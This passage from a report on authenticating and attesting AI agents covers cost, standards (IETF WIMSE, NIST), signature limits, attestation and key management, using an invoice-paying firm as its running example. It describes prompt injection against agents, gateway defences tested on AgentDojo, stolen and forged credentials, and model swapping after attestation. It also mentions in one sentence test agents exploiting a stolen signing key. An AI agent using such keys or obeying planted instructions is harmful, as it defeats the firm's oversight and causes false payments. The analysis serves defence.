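The signatures take very little computing time. If the firm's 20 agents make 40,000 tool calls a day, signing and verifying them all at the speeds Ali and colleagues measured would take 3.6 seconds of computing. AgentDID is slow because it waits for the blockchain during authentication and for a model during the live test. *From Neural Intent to Cryptographic Authorization* (2026) reports an 18-fold end-to-end delay for its own scheme and attributes agents' delays to model calls and aborted steps rather than cryptography. A firm comparing designs should therefore count the extra model calls and network lookups each design requires.

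AgentDID's registration cost an estimated $0.88 per agent, so registering 20 permanent agents would cost under $18. Registering each of the more than 180,000 sub-agents the firm might start in a year would cost about $160,000, and each sub-agent would wait 15 seconds before a job that may last only 40 seconds. The design makes more sense for long-lived agents that deal with strangers.

Prakash also tested AIP against 600 attacks. AIP rejected all of them, while ordinary signed tokens rejected 400. The test consisted of six attacks repeated 100 times each, and a fixed check will usually give the same result every time, so this is weaker evidence than 600 different attacks would provide. The two attacks that ordinary tokens missed broke rules that AIP introduces: a limit on the length of the delegation chain and a required note on the purpose of each step. A dishonest agent could satisfy the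 second rule by writing anything in the note.

### What the standards bodies have settled

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, has a working group on workload identity called WIMSE. By September 2026, the group had adopted *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) as the basis for its own draft. By adopting it, the group agreed to work on the text but did not approve it as a standard.

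The July version (IETF, 2026) applies WIMSE's work and OAuth to agents instead of defining new protocols. The first version treated agents as workloads and called static API keys "an antipattern for agent identity", according to *The IETF Just Told AI Agents to Get Certificates*, a blog post by the certificate vendor SecureW2.

Otsuka and colleagues disagree, arguing that firms cannot extend identity systems built for humans to agents, and that agents need infrastructure designed from first principles. But in their survey they rate SPIFFE and WIMSE as ready for production use, which gives some support to the IETF's approach. Existing standards seem sufficient for an approval that passes between two agents in one firm. The case for new infrastructure is stronger when a request crosses several agents and companies, because Otsuka and colleagues find no deployed standard for verifying the whole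 chain.

Two individual drafts propose partial solutions. *WIMSE Applicability for AI Agents* (Ni and Liu, 2026) proposes independent identities and credentials for agents. Prakash describes the design as a credential that binds an agent's identity to its owner's, which works between two parties but not along a chain. The draft's February version was set to expire on September 1, 2026.

*Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), a draft from Anthropic, addresses platforms that host many agents for each customer. Each agent gets an identifier that the platform may never reassign. The platform signs a statement for the agent, and the agent exchanges it for an access token at another organization's authorization server. That organization has to establish trust in the platform's issuer only once, not for each agent.

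NIST is at an earlier stage. Its February concept paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the announcement of a conference session. In the paper, Booth and colleagues asked the public basic questions about what counts as strong authentication for an agent, how to issue and revoke its keys, and whether to tie its identity to particular hardware or to an organization. In November 2026, NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* page summarized the responses but still invited comments on the scope of a possible project. A firm that wants to bind its agents' identities now must choose among existing tools without a finished guide.

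### What a valid signature leaves open

The payment agent may treat a valid signature as proof of a good approval, but that inference depends on several separate claims. Each claim needs its own evidence and requires the firm to trust something else.

| Claim about the approval | Evidence | What the firm still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| A particular key signed this text | Valid signature | The signature method |
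| The key belongs to "approval-agent" | Certificate | The issuer |
| The expected program held the key | The platform's check, or a signed report from the machine's chip | The platform or chip maker, and that no intruder is inside the program |
| The expected model produced the decision | A chip's report that covers the model, or a proof of the computation | The people who chose that model |
| The invoice deserved approval | Order, budget and delivery records | Whoever keeps those records |

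A stolen key defeats the second claim in practice for one agent, but an attacker who controls the issuer, the SPIRE server, can defeat it for all 20 by issuing certificates in any agent's name. OpenAI's test agents did something similar with their stolen signing key. Xu and colleagues' security proof doesn't cover this problem because it assumes that issuers act correctly. The firm can reduce the risk by keeping the issuer's key in tamper-resistant hardware and recording every certificate issued in a log the server cannot alter.

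Workload identity also doesn't by itself stop agents from sharing an identity. If the administrator's rule covers every program in the finance department's Kubernetes account, SPIRE will give all 20 agents the same name. Each will have a fresh key and a valid certificate, but a log that records only the name will show one identity. A signature then binds the approval to the group rather than to one agent, as it would if all 20 held the same key.

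Ali and colleagues measured how much identity checks add to other defences. They generated 2,000 artificial requests, 1,093 of them hostile, and compared versions of their prototype with different layers switched on. Of 101 requests with compromised credentials, access rules and policy blocked 93. The other eight had a legitimate role, tool and organization, and only the cryptographic checks caught them.

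The same checks made no difference to prompt injection, the planting of instructions for a model to follow. In the prototype, 96 of 206 such requests succeeded whether the cryptographic checks were on or off. The requests were synthetic, so this is not an estimate of how often real attacks succeed. But the lack of effect is expected, because a misled agent still signs with its own key. Otsuka and colleagues write that workload identity "authenticates the container and not the content". For the same reason, a correctly signed Agent Card can contain false claims, as Guirao Aguilera and colleagues note.

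Rules enforced outside the agent can stop some attacks that signatures miss. Ali and colleagues also built a gateway that refuses a payment or message unless the user named its destination or the organization's directory already contained it. It also refuses high-risk actions, such as deletions, that the user's request does not mention. On AgentDojo, a public benchmark of attacks on agents, the gateway blocked 523 of 588 attacks that required a consequential action, including 143 of 144 in banking, and allowed every necessary step in 91 of 97 legitimate tasks. The team replayed recorded tool calls, so the test shows what the gateway would stop if an agent fully obeyed the attacker, not how often a live model would obey. For the invoice firm, limiting payments to bank accounts already on file would probably prevent more false payments by misled agents than a stronger signature would.

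### Evidence of which model ran

In its December 2025 entry on rogue agents, OWASP wrote that "cryptographic attestation mechanisms for LLMs do not yet exist". Attestation here means evidence that lets others verify which model is running. OWASP instead recommended controlled hosting, regular staged attacks and monitoring of inputs and outputs. Its statement fairly described what most firms could use, but it was too broad, because two partial methods already existed.

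The first is confidential computing. A processor isolates a program from the rest of the machine, hashes the code it has loaded, and signs a report of that hash with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. If the loaded code also checks the hash of the model's weights, the numbers that determine the model's behavior, the report can show which model the machine loaded. Since its H100 generation, Nvidia has offered confidential computing on the graphics chips that run language models. The firm has to trust the manufacturer, and Ali and colleagues caution that attackers can sometimes extract secrets from protected hardware through side channels, such as the timing of its operations.

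The second method is a proof of inference, which shows mathematically that a given output came from running a committed set of weights on a given input. The verifier doesn't need to repeat the computation or see the weights. However, these proofs are slow to generate. zkLLM, a 2024 research system, took up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a 13-billion-parameter model, which is small by current standards. A firm might accept that delay for a payment of several million euros, but not for each of 40,000 tool calls a day.

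The agent identity designs of 2026 have not closed this gap. Ali and colleagues simulated hardware attestation with a shared key, without actually isolating the program, and they leave real hardware to future work. Their simulation still shows why attestation and credentials complement each other. Across ten sets of artificial requests, 92 requests passed every policy rule despite having a bad credential, a tampered program or both. The credential check caught 61 of these, the program check caught 58, and together they caught all 92.

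Xu and colleagues propose a different test, in which the issuer sends the agent a prompt and checks its answer for a watermark, a statistical pattern that the model's developer has built into the model's text. The test requires the developer to watermark the model, and they did not measure how well it works. An operator could pass by forwarding the prompt to the expected model. The issuer also runs the test only when granting the credential, so an operator could switch to a cheaper model the next day.

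Attestation is also harder when different organizations run the harness and the model. Many firms run the harness on their own machines but rent the model from its developer over the internet, so attestation of the firm's machines covers only the harness. To cover the model, the developer would have to provide a signed report from its own hardware with each answer, and the firm would need to know which weights to expect after every update.

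Even complete attestation would not show that the model's decision on the invoice was sound. If an invoice contains a hidden instruction, a proof of inference will correctly show that the approved model processed that invoice and approved it. The proof would help afterwards, because it would establish exactly what text the model had processed, and the operator could not deny it. Otsuka and colleagues treat the gap between what an agent is and what it will do as a structural failing of current identity systems, but an employee's badge doesn't guarantee good decisions either. It seems more reasonable to expect identity systems to establish who acted, and to leave the quality of the decision to the checks on orders, budgets and bank accounts.

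### Keys, company borders and anonymity

Managing the keys is likely to be a bigger burden for the firm than the delay from signing. If each certificate lasts an hour and SPIRE replaces it halfway through, 20 agents need 960 new certificates a day. The process is automatic, but every agent now depends on the issuer. An outage of less than half an hour does no harm because every agent has at least that long left on its certificate, but one that lasts over an hour stops every payment. Longer-lived certificates would make outages less serious but give a thief more time to use a stolen key. AIP has the same trade-off, since its first version relies on short-lived tokens and has no working system for revoking them.

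Prakash argues that SPIRE is unsuitable for short-lived agents because it needs dedicated servers and takes too long to issue certificates, but he gives no measurement of the delay. Otsuka and colleagues, however, consider SPIFFE the most mature option because it can issue temporary credentials at scale. Dedicated servers are a burden for a small firm, which may do better with the identity service of its existing cloud platform. The claim about speed needs testing before a firm relies on it.

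Signed logs may not remain reliable evidence over the long term, because both AIP and the prototype by Ali and colleagues use Ed25519, a signature method that a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break. This matters little for a message that expires in five minutes, but a firm that has to prove in 15 years who approved a payment may need to sign its old logs again with a newer method. Ali and colleagues tried one such method separately but did not build it into their prototype.

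Verifying identity takes more work when agents from different companies interact. The invoice firm and the credit bureau have to agree on which issuers to trust, what each identifier means, how quickly to report a stolen key and who pays if an issuer makes a mistake. Carleton's proposal would let them establish technical trust once per platform instead of once per agent. They would still need a contract to settle whether the bureau will compensate the firm for a wrong answer.

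Operators may also lose anonymity that they have good reason to want, as when a journalist's agent collects public records about a powerful company. Binding doesn't require a legal name, since a key can serve as a pseudonym that lets a service recognize a returning agent. But if the agent uses the same key everywhere, services can compare records and follow its activity. A DID on a public blockchain makes this easier, because anyone can look up the permanent identifier. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that repeated authentication can reveal sensitive patterns in an agent's behavior, but leave privacy to future work.

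An operator can reduce this tracking by using a different key for each service and disclosing only the credentials that the service needs. However, an operator whose agent cheats one service can then abandon that key and create a new one, so services will have reason to distrust new keys or demand a deposit. A service that only provides public information could reasonably accept an unknown key and limit the number of requests. The payment agent has no such reason to accept an anonymous approval, and the firm should require an identity that can be traced to a responsible person.
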